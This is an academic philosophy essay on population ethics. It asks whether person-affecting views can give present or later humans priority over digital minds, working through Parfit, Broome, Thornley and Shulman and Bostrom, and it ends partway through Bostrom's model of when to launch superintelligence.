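# Present people or the human species: whom person-affecting reasons can favour over digital minds

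## Existing people, possible people and digital minds

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. In *Population axiology*, Greaves gives two examples of decisions for which an ethics that assumes a fixed population is not enough: a couple deciding whether to have another child, and a government deciding how much to spend on slowing climate change, which may reduce the number of people the Earth can support. Some philosophers hold that people who exist have a claim on others that people who might exist lack. If so, humans may have priority over minds running on computers, at least until someone makes those minds.

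Suppose a country must decide how to use the power from a large dam. It can favour *present people*, the humans alive when it makes its choice, by running the turbines hard and selling its citizens cheap electricity, so that the dam wears out at about the time the youngest of them die. It can favour *later humans*, meaning biological humans not yet conceived, by running the turbines gently and charging more, so that the dam still serves people two centuries from now. Or it can favour *digital minds* by sending the power to a computing centre that will run a great many of them, each with a good life. Digital minds are minds run on computer hardware and assumed, for the argument, to have interests that matter morally.

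### What digital minds could gain

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe digital minds as machines that have conscious experiences and desires, and that can reason and make their own decisions. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) also allows for minds that have strong desires but few or no conscious experiences. Whether any machine will ever fit either description is a separate dispute. The moral question is what reason anyone would have to create such minds, or to prefer humans to them, if such minds could exist.

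The question is pressing because digital minds might become what Shulman and Bostrom call *super-beneficiaries*, beings that turn resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways this could happen. The simplest is copying, since anyone with the hardware can duplicate software quickly and exactly. A digital population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of one human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Even if each digital mind had a claim no stronger than a human's, the claims of such a population would add up.

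Digital minds would also have lower living costs, because they need no housing or transport and do not fall ill or age as bodies do. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, which is 120 times as much life. The ratio is hypothetical and rests on a forecast that hardware able to run a mind will become much cheaper than a human brain and body.

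Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Running faster requires paying for more hardware, so a single digital mind could use wealth to fit more experience into each year, which no human can do.

Some of the other routes, such as very intense pleasures or preferences that are very easy to satisfy, matter only on particular theories of well-being, but low living costs matter on nearly all of them. So anyone who accepts *totalism*, the theory that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total well-being, has a strong reason to send the dam's power to the computing centre. Shulman and Bostrom extend this reasoning to conclude that, once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian who assumes that everyone will comply ought to give all resources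 to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish if it is of no further use.

### Making people happy and making happy people

One way to resist is to deny that the happiness people would have is a reason to create them. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued for this in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), with a story about a country called Fervia. The king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians will become part of the country. The average does rise, but no Fervian is any happier. The king has played on the word "Fervians", which refers to a larger group after the annexation than before it. Narveson thought that people who want to increase the general happiness by having happy children make the same mistake. The child is happy, but we can't say that being born made the child *happier*, because there was no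 earlier state to compare with.

Decades later, after giving up utilitarianism, Narveson still held that nobody gives life to a person, because before the person exists there is no one to receive it. The computing centre fits the story well, because its minds could raise both the total and the average happiness of the country's inhabitants while every present citizen gained nothing or ended up worse off.

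In 1973 Narveson put the idea into a slogan, which Broome (2005) quotes in *Should We Value Population?*: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The slogan rests on two separate claims. The first is the *person-affecting principle*, that an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for someone. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, which Thornley calls existence anticomparativism in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. If we accept only the principle, a defender of the computing centre could still reply that creating the minds is better for *them*. Adding existence anticomparativism rules out that reply.

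The *intuition of neutrality*, as Broome named it, is the thought that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. Broome used road safety to show how deeply people hold this intuition. Safer roads save people who go on to have children and grandchildren, and the total welfare of these descendants will usually exceed that of the people saved. Yet economists leave the descendants out when they estimate the value of road safety. A shortage of resources does not explain the omission, since the people saved use resources too.

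Broome shares the intuition but thinks it is false, at least as a claim about goodness. Suppose that adding a person at welfare level 5 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and that adding the same person at level 100 does too. Then the two enlarged worlds must be equally good. But they are not, because the added person is far better off in one of them. So "neither better nor worse" cannot mean "equally good" across a range of good lives, and Broome argues that other readings also fail. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) argues that the intuition survives on the right interpretation. Broome allows that it may survive as a claim about what people ought to do, and many opponents of the computing centre would want to use it in that form.

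Hardly anyone is neutral about creating miserable people. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines two buttons, neither of which affects anyone who already exists. One would create Eve, who would be happy for sixty years, and the other would create Zeke, who would suffer for sixty years. It seems fine not to press Eve's button, but clearly wrong to press Zeke's. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, called this pair of judgements the *Asymmetry*. On this view, there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would be worse than no life, but little or no moral reason to create a life because it would be worth living. If the Asymmetry holds for digital minds, a computing centre full of suffering minds would be a moral disaster, but leaving the centre empty would be no loss, even if happy minds could have filled it.

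The asymmetry is intuitive but hard to explain. Narveson's explanation was that breaking a duty requires a victim, while keeping one does not. There is no one whom a childless couple have failed to make happy, but a couple who knowingly have a miserable child could have prevented that child's misery. McMahan objected that if coming into existence never makes anyone better or worse off, that explains why we have no reason to create Eve, but it also removes the reason not to create Zeke. Narveson could recover both judgements by allowing that creation can harm or benefit someone, and then adding that an act is wrong only if there is or will be someone for whom it is worse. But if creation can harm or benefit someone, a quite different kind of person-affecting view also becomes possible.

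### Whose welfare counts

Philosophers disagree about which people count, and a small case shows how their views differ. Rosa already exists. She can keep her savings and live at welfare level 10, or spend some of them to bring Tom into existence, in which case she lives at 8 and he lives at 9. Any life above zero is worth living. For simplicity, the value of an outcome is the total welfare of the people who count, as in similar examples by Greaves.

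*Presentism* counts only those who exist at the time of the choice, and *necessitarianism* counts only those who will exist whichever option the chooser takes. Here that means only Rosa counts, so on both views keeping the savings is better, by 10 to 8.

*Actualism* counts everyone who exists or will exist, given what the chooser does. If Rosa keeps her savings, Tom never exists, so he doesn't count, and keeping them was better by 10 to 8. If she creates Tom, he counts, and creating him was better by 17 to 10. Actualism therefore implies that she did the right thing either way. Greaves regards this as a structural fault, because which of two outcomes is better should not depend on which one happens.

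On a *wide person-affecting view*, being created with a good life benefits the one created. Parfit (2017) defends such a view in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. He grants that never existing would not have been worse for Tom, but holds that benefits need not be comparative, since a good life is good for the person who has it whatever the alternative was. Tom's 9 therefore counts, and creating him is better by 17 to 10.

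Presentism and necessitarianism give different verdicts if Tom will come into existence next year whatever Rosa does. Suppose she can either keep all her savings (Rosa 10, Tom 4) or set some aside for him (Rosa 8, Tom 9).

| View | Tom will exist only if Rosa creates him | Tom will exist whatever Rosa does |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Keep the savings, 10 to 8 | Keep the savings, 10 to 8 |
| Necessitarianism | Keep the savings, 10 to 8 | Set some aside, 17 to 14 |
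| Actualism | Depends on what Rosa does | Set some aside, 17 to 14 |
| Wide view | Create Tom, 17 to 10 | Set some aside, 17 to 14 |

Presentism looks bad in the right-hand column, where it lets Rosa ignore someone she knows will exist. Greaves reports that it has few if any serious defenders. Necessitarianism does better there, but adding an option can change its verdict. If Rosa also has an option on which Tom never exists, he is no longer someone who will exist whatever she does. His welfare then doesn't count, and keeping the savings beats setting some aside by 10 to 8, even though those two outcomes are the same as before.

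The wide view avoids these troubles. Parfit supports it by arguing that if creating someone miserable like Zeke is bad for him, even though he would not otherwise have been better off, then creating someone like Eve should be good for her in the same way. Pummer's position suggests the reply that Zeke, once created, has a complaint, while an Eve who never exists has none. Parfit accepts that complaints may matter more than gratitude, but thinks this is a difference of degree. In the dam case, the wide view implies that happy digital minds would benefit from their own creation, and their low living costs would count in their favour much as they do on totalism. So anyone who invokes a person-affecting principle to defend humans needs one of the narrower views.

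### Changing who exists

Those narrower views face a well-known difficulty when a choice changes who comes to exist. Parfit's example is a woman called Clare. If she conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that has no early effects but kills at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a child without the disease, who will live to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait. But a child conceived two months later is a different child. The one who dies at forty has a life well worth living, and would never have existed if Clare had waited. So if she conceives now, she seems to have made nobody worse off. This is the *non-identity problem*. A choice that changes who is born may leave later people badly off, even though they would not have been better off under any alternative.

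Parfit thought that ordinary language makes it harder to see that no particular child gains if Clare waits to have a child. "Waiting would be better for her child" sounds true, and in a sense it is, but "her child" there means whichever child Clare turns out to have.

On presentism and necessitarianism neither child counts, since neither exists now and whether either ever exists depends on Clare's choice. On actualism only the child she actually has counts, and that child has lost nothing. The wide view gives the answer most people want, that Clare should have the child who lives to eighty, because she would benefit that child much more than the one who lives to forty. Pummer tries to reach the same answer without counting happy lives as reasons to create people. On this view, any suffering in a life, even a happy one, is a reason against creating it, so there can be a duty to choose the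 future whose people suffer less. This helps when the worse lives contain more suffering, but it looks less suited to Clare's case, where the choice is mainly between a shorter good life and a longer one.

Discussions of such cases often use the term "merely possible people", which can be confusing because it has two meanings. The Uehiro Centre's *How Important Is Population Ethics* (2014) defines a merely possible person as someone whose future existence depends on what people do now. Its example is Linda, who never exists because her would-be parents never meet. But someone whose existence depends on what people do may still come to exist, as Linda would have if her parents had met. Parfit uses "merely possible" only for people who never exist.

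It is safer to ask separately whether a person exists yet, whether the person's existence depends on the choice being made, and whether the person will in fact ever exist. Someone who will exist if the chooser takes one option but not if the chooser takes another is a *contingent person*. Arrhenius (2003) calls such people "uniquely realizable" in *The person-affecting restriction, comparativism, and the moral status of potential people*. The answers to the three questions are largely independent. Tom, who is due next year whatever Rosa does, does not exist yet but is not contingent. Clare's two possible children are both contingent, but only one of them will ever exist. Presentism draws its line by the first question, necessitarianism by the second and actualism by the third.

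### A defence of humans

A narrow person-affecting principle appeals to anyone worried about the computing centre. It implies that the happiness digital minds would have is no reason to create them, so it hardly matters that the dam could support 120 times as much digital life as human life. Shulman and Bostrom set out the argument that if duties are owed only to existing people, there is no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and there is a duty not to create them if doing so would harm existing people. This argument does not require a human's pain or pleasure to weigh more than a digital mind's, so a defender of humans can grant digital minds full moral standing and still decline to build them.

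The defence works only until the digital minds are running. After that they are existing people too, and on a person-affecting principle their interests count like anyone else's. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that if only existing people matter, there is no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They expect most people to reject such a strict view and to find it easier to accept one that gives existing people some extra weight. They also remark in passing that the duty not to create super-beneficiaries would presumably lapse if the humans harmed belonged to a later generation.

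Narveson did not offer the principle as a protection for humanity. He ends his 1967 paper by asking whether there is any moral point in the existence of a human race as such, and answers that, on utilitarian grounds, there is not. He thought someone might prefer a universe with people in it to an empty one, but that this preference was no part of morality. The humans who would use the dam's power two centuries from now do not exist at the moment of choice, and neither do the minds in the unbuilt computing centre. This raises the question of which humans a person-affecting principle would defend against digital minds, if it defends any.

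## Why later humans are as contingent as digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom say the duty not to create super-beneficiaries would presumably lapse if the humans harmed belonged to a later generation, because the "butterfly effects" of our choice would change which humans come into existence.

Suppose the country promises the computing centre all of the dam's power, starting 120 years from now, and that nobody alive today loses anything by it. Humans living two centuries from now will have less electricity than humans would have had then without the promise. But if the country had kept the dam for human use, these people would never have existed, and others would have lived in their place. It is therefore hard to find any human whom the promise leaves worse off.

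That puts later humans on a par with digital minds. Step by step, the parity argument runs as follows:

1. Only people who will exist whichever option we choose can ground a person-affecting priority over digital minds.
2. A large choice about digital minds changes which humans parents later conceive.
3. So later humans are contingent people, just as digital minds are.
4. So the priority does not reach later humans.

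The conclusion implies only that if "they need never exist" is a reason for passing over digital minds, it is also a reason for passing over later humans. It leaves open how much later humans matter, and it gives nobody a reason to prefer digital minds.

A presentist reaches the same conclusion without the second premise, since later humans do not exist at the time of the choice. The premise matters for necessitarians, who counted Tom when he was due next year whatever Rosa did. If later humans were like Tom, a necessitarian could protect them and still disregard digital minds.

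### How the choice changes who is conceived

Later humans are not like Tom. As Parfit observes, most people would never have existed if their parents' lives had gone even slightly differently before they conceived. Even a small change in the timing of conception is enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg, which makes a different child. A country that builds a huge computing centre changes the price of electricity, the jobs people take, the towns they move to, whom they meet and what time they get home. Some couples never form, and others conceive a month later than they would have. Their children then change other people's lives in turn. Parfit remarks that these effects, unlike ripples in a pool, do not die away as they spread, so each choice would lead to a quite different set of people in the further future.

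*Infinite utility* (2021) states a general form of the claim, that plausibly any two futures eventually have no individuals in common. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, explain what this means for person-affecting views. If existing is neither better nor worse for anyone than never existing, our acts can apparently benefit only people alive today and possibly those who will be here "very soon".

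All this assumes that someone who grew from a different egg and sperm would be a different person. Few philosophers in this debate dispute that, although some propose treating different people in the two futures as each other's counterparts, or treating the next generation as a single beneficiary.

### The same loss, with and without a change of people

Suppose we can create either 20 billion digital minds or none. The 8 billion present people fare equally well either way. If we create no digital minds, 10 billion later humans will live at welfare level 60. If we create them, 10 billion later humans will live at 20, because the digital minds will use resources that humans would otherwise have had. Each digital mind will live at 40. The numbers are invented, and all of these lives are worth living.

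Without the digital minds, the later humans have a total welfare of 600 billion. With them, the later humans have 200 billion and the digital minds have 800 billion, for a total of 1,000 billion. Present people add the same amount to both totals, so the table leaves them out. The table shows what each view implies, first on the realistic assumption that the choice changes who is conceived, and then on the assumption that parents conceive exactly the same humans either way.

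| View | Different later humans exist | The same later humans exist |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Neither option is better | Neither option is better |
| Necessitarianism | Neither option is better | Create none, 600 to 200 |
| Actualism | Depends on what we choose | Depends on what we choose |
| Wide view | Create them, 1,000 to 600 | Create them, 1,000 to 600 |

Necessitarianism is the only view whose entry changes. When the same humans exist in both outcomes, each of them loses 40 points, and the digital minds don't count because they are contingent, so a necessitarian would refuse to create even trillions of digital minds. When different humans exist, nobody who counts gains or loses anything. A necessitarian would then see nothing wrong with the 10 billion humans at 20, even if we got only one digital mind in exchange, or none. It seems strange for so much to depend on when couples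 happen to conceive.

Actualism has the same entry in both columns, but for different reasons. If our choice changes which humans exist, whichever choice we make is right. If we create the digital minds, the people who count are the humans at 20 and the digital minds, none of whom would have existed otherwise, so creating the digital minds was better by 1,000 to nothing. If we create none, the humans at 60 count, and that choice was better by 600 to nothing. If the same humans exist in both outcomes, their loss counts either way, and creating the digital minds is right only because 20 billion of them are enough to outweigh it. With 5 billion, creating them would be worse by 600 to 400, even though they would count once they existed. So actualism can favour later humans over a small digital population, but only if the same humans exist either way.

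On the wide view, the verdict is the same in both columns because it doesn't matter who the later humans are. Their fall from 60 to 20 counts heavily against creating the digital minds, but a digital mind's good life counts as much as an equally good human one. Ten billion digital minds at level 40 would exactly balance the loss to the later humans, and any more would outweigh it. Since digital minds may need far fewer resources than humans, a defender of humanity cannot expect the number of digital minds to stay below 10 billion.

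Even the necessitarian verdict in the right-hand column, which favours later humans, depends on a further assumption. Thornley distinguishes *hard* person-affecting views, which forbid creating happy people at the expense of anyone who would exist anyway, from *soft* ones, which can permit it if the new lives are good enough. On a soft view, it may be permissible to create the digital minds even if the later humans would have existed either way. When the choice changes which humans exist, nobody who would exist anyway loses anything in this example, so even a hard view does not forbid creating the digital minds.

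Someone who accepts the Asymmetry would object to creating later humans whose welfare would be below zero, because creating miserable people is wrong even if they would not otherwise have existed. The same objection applies equally to creating miserable digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that on such views we ought to accept large losses to existing humans, if necessary, to avoid creating digital minds with terrible lives.

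Michael St. Jules describes a more drastic case in *Repugnance and replacement*. In one future, 8 billion present humans and a trillion later humans have lives worth 2,000 each, served by 10 trillion artificial minds with lives worth 1 each. In another, the present humans die early with lives worth 10 each, the later humans never exist, and 11 trillion artificial minds have lives worth 10,000 each. Additive wide views favour the second future, which contains more than fifty times as much welfare, while presentism and necessitarianism favour the first.

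The trillion later humans don't affect this ranking, though it may seem to protect humanity. Suppose the 8 billion live out their long lives at 2,000 before the artificial minds take over, and still no later human ever exists. Presentism and necessitarianism now rank the two futures equally, because present people no longer die early.

### Children born soon after the choice

Later humans are those not yet conceived, and the premise about conception isn't true of all of them. Some couples will conceive before the choice affects them, so their children will exist whichever option we choose. These children are necessary people even though they don't exist yet, and a necessitarian has to count them.

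Few later humans will be conceived too early for the choice to change who they are. Parents have more than 100 million babies a year, so if it took a month for the choice to affect the timing of nearly every conception, there would be about 8 million such people, fewer than one in a thousand of the 10 billion in the example. If each fell from 60 to 20, their combined loss would be 320 million points. Necessitarians would then oppose creating the digital minds, because nothing else that counts on their view is at stake. But if creating the digital minds made each of the 8 billion present people better off by just a twentieth of a point, their combined gain of 400 million points would outweigh that loss and reverse the verdict.

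A slower policy would have a longer window before it changed who was conceived. But even a law passed today that took effect only in 2080 would begin to affect conceptions before then, because people would discuss it, vote on it and plan around it, and small disturbances in one place soon change conceptions in others. In any case, a necessitarian who counts the people conceived within the window extends the protection of present people by only a few weeks or years, which doesn't reach the humans of the next century.

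### Near-certain humans and optional machines

A more natural objection is that later humans are less contingent than digital minds, because there will almost certainly be humans in 2150 whatever we decide about computers, whereas we could decide never to create a digital mind.

But it is certain only that *some* humans will exist, not that any particular human will. Parfit found the same ambiguity in "her child", which could mean whichever child Clare turned out to have or one particular child. "Creating digital minds will make the humans of 2150 worse off" can mean that whoever lives then will be worse off than whoever would have lived then otherwise, which may well be true. It can also mean that particular people will be worse off than they would have been, which is false if the choice changes who is conceived. A narrow person-affecting principle needs the second meaning, because it requires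 someone for whom the outcome is worse.

It is also far from obvious that digital minds are optional in a way that later humans are not. Humanity as a whole could decline to create them, but a single country or company that declines may find that others create them anyway. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, includes the expectation that whatever leads people to create the first digital mind will persist, so that many more soon follow. It also includes a scenario in which people create a million of them in five years without much thought, then realise what they are doing and stop. If the first forecast is right, any one country could be about as certain that *some* digital minds will exist as that some later humans will.

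Digital minds might even be less contingent than later humans in one respect. A child's identity depends on accidents of timing, but engineers could write a piece of software and store it for decades. If they were going to run that software under either of two energy policies, the same digital mind might exist under both, while the humans born in those decades would differ. A necessitarian choosing between the policies would then count the digital mind and disregard the humans. However, Shulman and Bostrom allow that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. The example also doesn't help a digital mind when the choice is whether to create it. Still, it shows that a necessitarian has no general reason to expect humans to be the ones who count.

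The fact that later humans will almost certainly exist could matter for a different reason. Perhaps we have no duty to create anyone, but if somebody will exist in any case, we ought to choose the future in which whoever exists lives better. In the example, this would favour humans at 60 over humans at 20 without giving us any reason to create digital minds. The combination is attractive, but it no longer depends on anyone's having been made worse off, and it is one of the views that Thornley's dilemma is meant to challenge.

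### Could a large future population be necessary?

Michael Plant used a necessitarian view to argue for helping long-lived creatures that already exist, such as humans and dogs but not chickens or ants, instead of trying to improve the long run, because future populations would consist of contingent individuals. Carl Shulman replied in 2019 that necessitarians may have more reason to care about the distant future than they suppose, because there are three ways in which enormous numbers of necessary people might be around to benefit.

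If life extension let present people live for thousands of years, they would be among the inhabitants of the distant future, and a necessitarian would count them throughout. Gustafsson and Kosonen estimate that people would live for about 770 years on average if they stopped ageing but kept the 0.13 per cent yearly risk of death that Americans of about thirty faced in 2019. For someone who could otherwise expect another fifty years, a chance of more than 8 per cent of receiving such a treatment would put most of their expected life more than a century from now.

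There may also be aliens far away. On standard physics, nothing we do can affect them faster than light could reach them, and our galaxy alone is about 100,000 light-years across. Until our influence arrives, the same aliens are born whatever we choose, so they are necessary people from our point of view. Once it arrives, it begins to change which aliens are born. But if those alive at that moment live for a very long time, a civilisation descended from ours might reach them and do them a great deal of good.

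The last is *fission*, in which one person divides into two or more successors, each psychologically continuous with the original. Suppose we scan a present person's brain and run several copies on computers. If each copy counts as a continuation of someone who already exists, each may count as a necessary person, and the number of necessary people could grow indefinitely. Some philosophers hold that someone who divides this way ceases to exist. If they are right, the copies are new people and the argument fails.

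These possibilities show that necessitarians can have reason to care about the distant future, but not for the sake of later humans. The beneficiaries would be present people, aliens and copies of present people. Shulman points out that in the alien case, the descendants of present humans would matter only as a means of helping someone else. Fission would even favour some digital minds, because the copies would run on computers. If a copy of a present person and a community of humans not yet conceived needed the same electricity, only the copy would have a claim to it on this view.

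### Climate change and the weaker priority

If narrow person-affecting principles don't protect later humans against digital minds, they don't protect them against any other threat either. Shulman and Bostrom say that a strict principle may even give us a moral reason *not* to act on climate change, if the measures would burden the present generation.

In Parfit's example, a large community chooses a cheap energy policy. Centuries later, the resulting floods, droughts, heat waves and hurricanes kill many people. Those people would never have existed without the policy, and their lives were worth living, so the policy was worse for none of them. Parfit thought the policy would clearly be wrong, and concluded that the narrow principles are false. David Boonin, whom Parfit discusses, accepts the opposite conclusion about a similar case, in which toxic waste leaks after five hundred years and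 kills tens of thousands. He grants that choosing the dangerous policy makes things go much worse, but holds that it is not wrong if it is worse for no one. He admits that this is hard to believe, but defends it because he finds every other solution even less plausible.

The cheap energy policy has the same structure as creating the digital minds in the example. In each case later humans live worse than other humans would have lived, but none of them can claim a personal loss. So someone who wants to protect later humans from digital minds on person-affecting grounds must also explain why those grounds don't excuse a polluter. I know of no narrow principle that would do both. The obvious fix is to count the welfare of whoever comes to exist, but that would include digital minds too.

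The less strict view, which only gives existing people extra weight, can still protect them when they would lose welfare. Suppose that creating the 20 billion digital minds also takes 10 points from each of the 8 billion present people, or 80 billion points in all. Creating the digital minds would otherwise bring a net gain of 400 billion, so without extra weight it is still better to create them. If a point of welfare for a present person counts six times as much as anyone else's, the loss to present people counts as 480 billion and it is better not to. The two options are equally good at a weight of five. With 40 billion digital minds, the net gain would be 1,200 billion and that weight would rise to fifteen, and a large enough population of digital minds can outweigh the loss to present people at any fixed weight.

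But later humans get none of this extra weight. In the original example, where present people lose nothing, the result is still 1,000 to 600 in favour of creating the digital minds, however large the weight is. The view solves the climate problem by giving later humans some weight, but it gives that weight to contingent people in general.

Shulman and Bostrom think that uncertainty about population ethics might lead to a similar compromise. Depending on how one handles the uncertainty, one might conclude that all resources should go to super-beneficiaries, even if that is unlikely to be the best use of them. They think it more plausible that one would set aside at least some resources for humans who already exist, even while thinking it likely that super-beneficiaries would make better use of them.

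What Parfit calls a *Two-Tier View* might do better for later humans. On such a view, we have some moral reason not to choose the policy that gives future people worse lives, but the reason is weaker than it would be if the same people would exist under either policy and this one were worse for them. A defender of humans could add that this weaker reason covers only how well later people live, not whether to create additional ones. That would put later humans ahead of digital minds in the example, but the defender would need an argument for treating the choice between two sets of future people so differently from the choice whether to add one. The contingency of later humans can't justify the difference, because digital minds are contingent too.

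### Thornley's dilemma

So far the parity argument has assumed the person-affecting premise. Thornley (2024), in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, argues that the premise is false. Thornley argues against the claim that, other things being equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would have good lives. This claim is about what we may do, so the argument also applies to people who accept that happy lives make the world better but deny that anyone has to create them.

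Suppose we must create either Amy, with a barely good life at level 1, or Bobby, with a wonderful life at level 100. *Narrow* views, in Thornley's sense, permit either choice. Now add the option of creating both at level 10. Someone who holds a narrow view has to say which of the three options are permissible, and Thornley argues that every answer is implausible.

If creating Amy alone at 1 is still permissible, we may give her a worse life than she would have in another option, where everyone's lives are good and equal. If creating both at 10 is permissible, we may reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 just to add Amy with a mediocre life. And if the only permissible choice is to create Bobby at 100, then adding an option that is itself wrong to choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before. Thornley compares this to an old story about the philosopher Sidney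 Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry.

The other half of the dilemma concerns views that require us to create Bobby when the choice is between Amy at 1 and Bobby at 100, but leave us free to create nobody. Thornley calls these views *wide*, but they differ from the wide view in the table, on which a good life is a reason to create someone. They might let later humans count, on the ground that somebody will exist anyway, while leaving the creation of digital minds optional.

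Thornley's objection uses two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy at 1. Pulling the right lever prevents the creation of Bobby, who will otherwise exist at 100. If someone ties the levers together, so that we can pull only both or neither, we are choosing between Amy and Bobby, and on a wide view it is wrong to pull both. Now untie them and let us decide about the left lever first. Three assumptions seem reasonable:

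- Whether it is wrong to pull both levers does not depend on whether they are tied together.
- It is not wrong to pull the left lever and create Amy.
- Whether it is wrong to pull the right lever does not depend on whether we pulled the left one earlier.

The first two assumptions imply that once we have created Amy, it is wrong to pull the right lever. The third implies that pulling it is wrong even if we never created Amy. So we are required to create Bobby, which a person-affecting view denies. To avoid this conclusion, someone with a wide view must give up one of the assumptions. Giving up the last would mean that before we could advise a friend on whether to have a happy child, we would need to know how happy their earlier children were.

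### Replies to the dilemma

Defenders of narrow views can accept that a new option changes what is permissible. Roberts (2017), in *Is a person-affecting solution to the nonidentity problem impossible?*, defends the related claim that whether one outcome is worse than another may depend partly on what happens in a third. St. Jules made a similar reply to a version of the argument that Thornley posted on a forum as EJT (2024), in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*. Morgenbesser's change of mind is silly because cherry pie has no bearing on the merits of apple and blueberry. But the option of creating both Amy and Bobby adds a way Amy could have been better off, and someone with person-affecting sympathies already has a reason to care about that. I think this makes the change of verdict much less silly than Morgenbesser's, though it doesn't make the verdict intuitive to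 anyone who lacks those sympathies.

For wide views, St. Jules suggests that we should choose a whole plan in advance. A plan that ends with Amy alone is impermissible while a plan that ends with Bobby alone is available. Once we have created Amy, the second plan is no longer available, and we may decline to create Bobby. Any mistake was in failing to commit earlier. Thornley asks whom the commitment would have benefited. It isn't better for Amy. If it is better for Bobby, that seems to be because existing is better for him than not existing, which gives us some reason to say that we should create him whether or not Amy exists.

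Thornley reports a reply from Olle Risberg, who pointed out that tying the levers together also removes two options, creating both people and creating neither. Risberg suggested that this may be why the tie matters. Thornley answers with a case that has four buttons, one each for creating Amy alone, Bobby alone, both and neither. Risberg's suggestion would permit us to press the button for Amy alone even though the button for Bobby alone is right beside it. Someone drawn to a wide view would hardly want that.

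Lukas Gloor rejects the demand for a complete theory. Gloor holds that we may care mainly about people who exist or are sure to exist, and that we owe possible people only a minimum of consideration. Having a less happy child when it would have been easy to have a happier one falls below that minimum, but having a child at 20 does not, even if the parents could have had a much happier one by waiting fifteen years. This is close to how many people think about having children. But the minimum covers everyone whose existence depends on our choice, so a future human and a future digital mind would have the same modest claim to it.

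St. Jules and Gloor both keep person-affecting ideas, although St. Jules agrees that Thornley's arguments leave rather little room for plausible versions. Thornley concludes that governments and individuals should probably do more to prevent human extinction, because happy future generations would be an additional reason to do so. But the argument doesn't depend on Amy and Bobby being human. If it shows that we are required, other things being equal, to create people who would have good lives, the same requirement applies to happy digital minds, and the priority that present people seemed to have over digital minds is also in doubt.

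## What follows if only people alive now count

Someone could accept the parity argument and still hope that it makes little practical difference. If the human species died out tomorrow, everyone alive today would die too, so perhaps a principle that protects the 8 billion people alive now also protects the species.

Presentism, the view that only people alive now count, can give us reason to favour humans over digital minds only while those people are alive. Suppose a virus made everyone infertile but did no other harm. Present people could live out their lives in comfort, and the last of them would die a little over a century from now. Many would grieve, and their interests may include their wishes for their children and for humanity. Apart from that grief and those wishes, a presentist has no reason to think this future worse than one in which humans continue for a million years.

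Matthew Barnett, whose concern for people alive today leads him to oppose a pause in AI development, offers a starker comparison. In one future, everyone alive today gets another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone alive today spends two years in misery and dies painfully, and a new set of biological humans replaces them. The human species survives only in the second future, but Barnett expects most people to prefer the first.

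He is probably right, but in his example present people gain enormously if the species does not survive, so someone who cares a good deal about the species could still choose the utopia. A fairer test would give present people the same lives in both futures. A presentist would then have no preference between human, alien and digital successors.

### A gamble on longer lives

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines whether and when to launch a *superintelligence*, roughly an AI system far more capable than any human. A successful launch could advance medicine so far that present people stop ageing, but launching puts the species at risk, because everyone dies if it goes badly.

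He adopts what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of existing people and so comes close to presentism. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which also considers everyone who might ever live, for later work. He also sets aside a group of topics he calls "arcane", including digital minds with moral status. His models therefore cover what present people should want for themselves, and not whether a superintelligence, or the minds it might create, would have interests of their own.

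Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but will die before long without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some medical revolution everyone now alive will die within a few decades.

His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. Present people have about 40 years left on average. If the superintelligence gave everyone the yearly risk of death that healthy 20-year-olds face in rich countries, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, if *x* is below about 97 per cent.

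The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. With a constant yearly risk, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so never launching is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better for present people if

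*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If people can expect 40 more years without the launch and 1,400 with it, at equal quality, this again gives a limit of 97 per cent. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 per cent. The result depends heavily on how much life the superintelligence adds. If it raised life expectancy only from 40 more years to 60, the limit would fall to 33 per cent at equal quality, or to 67 per cent if life after the launch were twice as good.

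The inequality does not include later humans, so a 90 per cent chance of extinction counts only as a 90 per cent chance that each person alive now loses the 40 years they could otherwise expect. A 90 per cent chance of an accident that killed all but a few thousand people, whose descendants then rebuilt civilisation, would count as almost exactly as bad.

### Waiting for a safer launch

Nobody has to choose between launching today and never launching. Safety research could make a later launch less dangerous, but some present people would die while they waited for it. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year. If *p* is the risk at a given moment and *r* is the rate at which it is falling, then waiting a little longer pays as long as

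*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *m*₀ − *m*₁.

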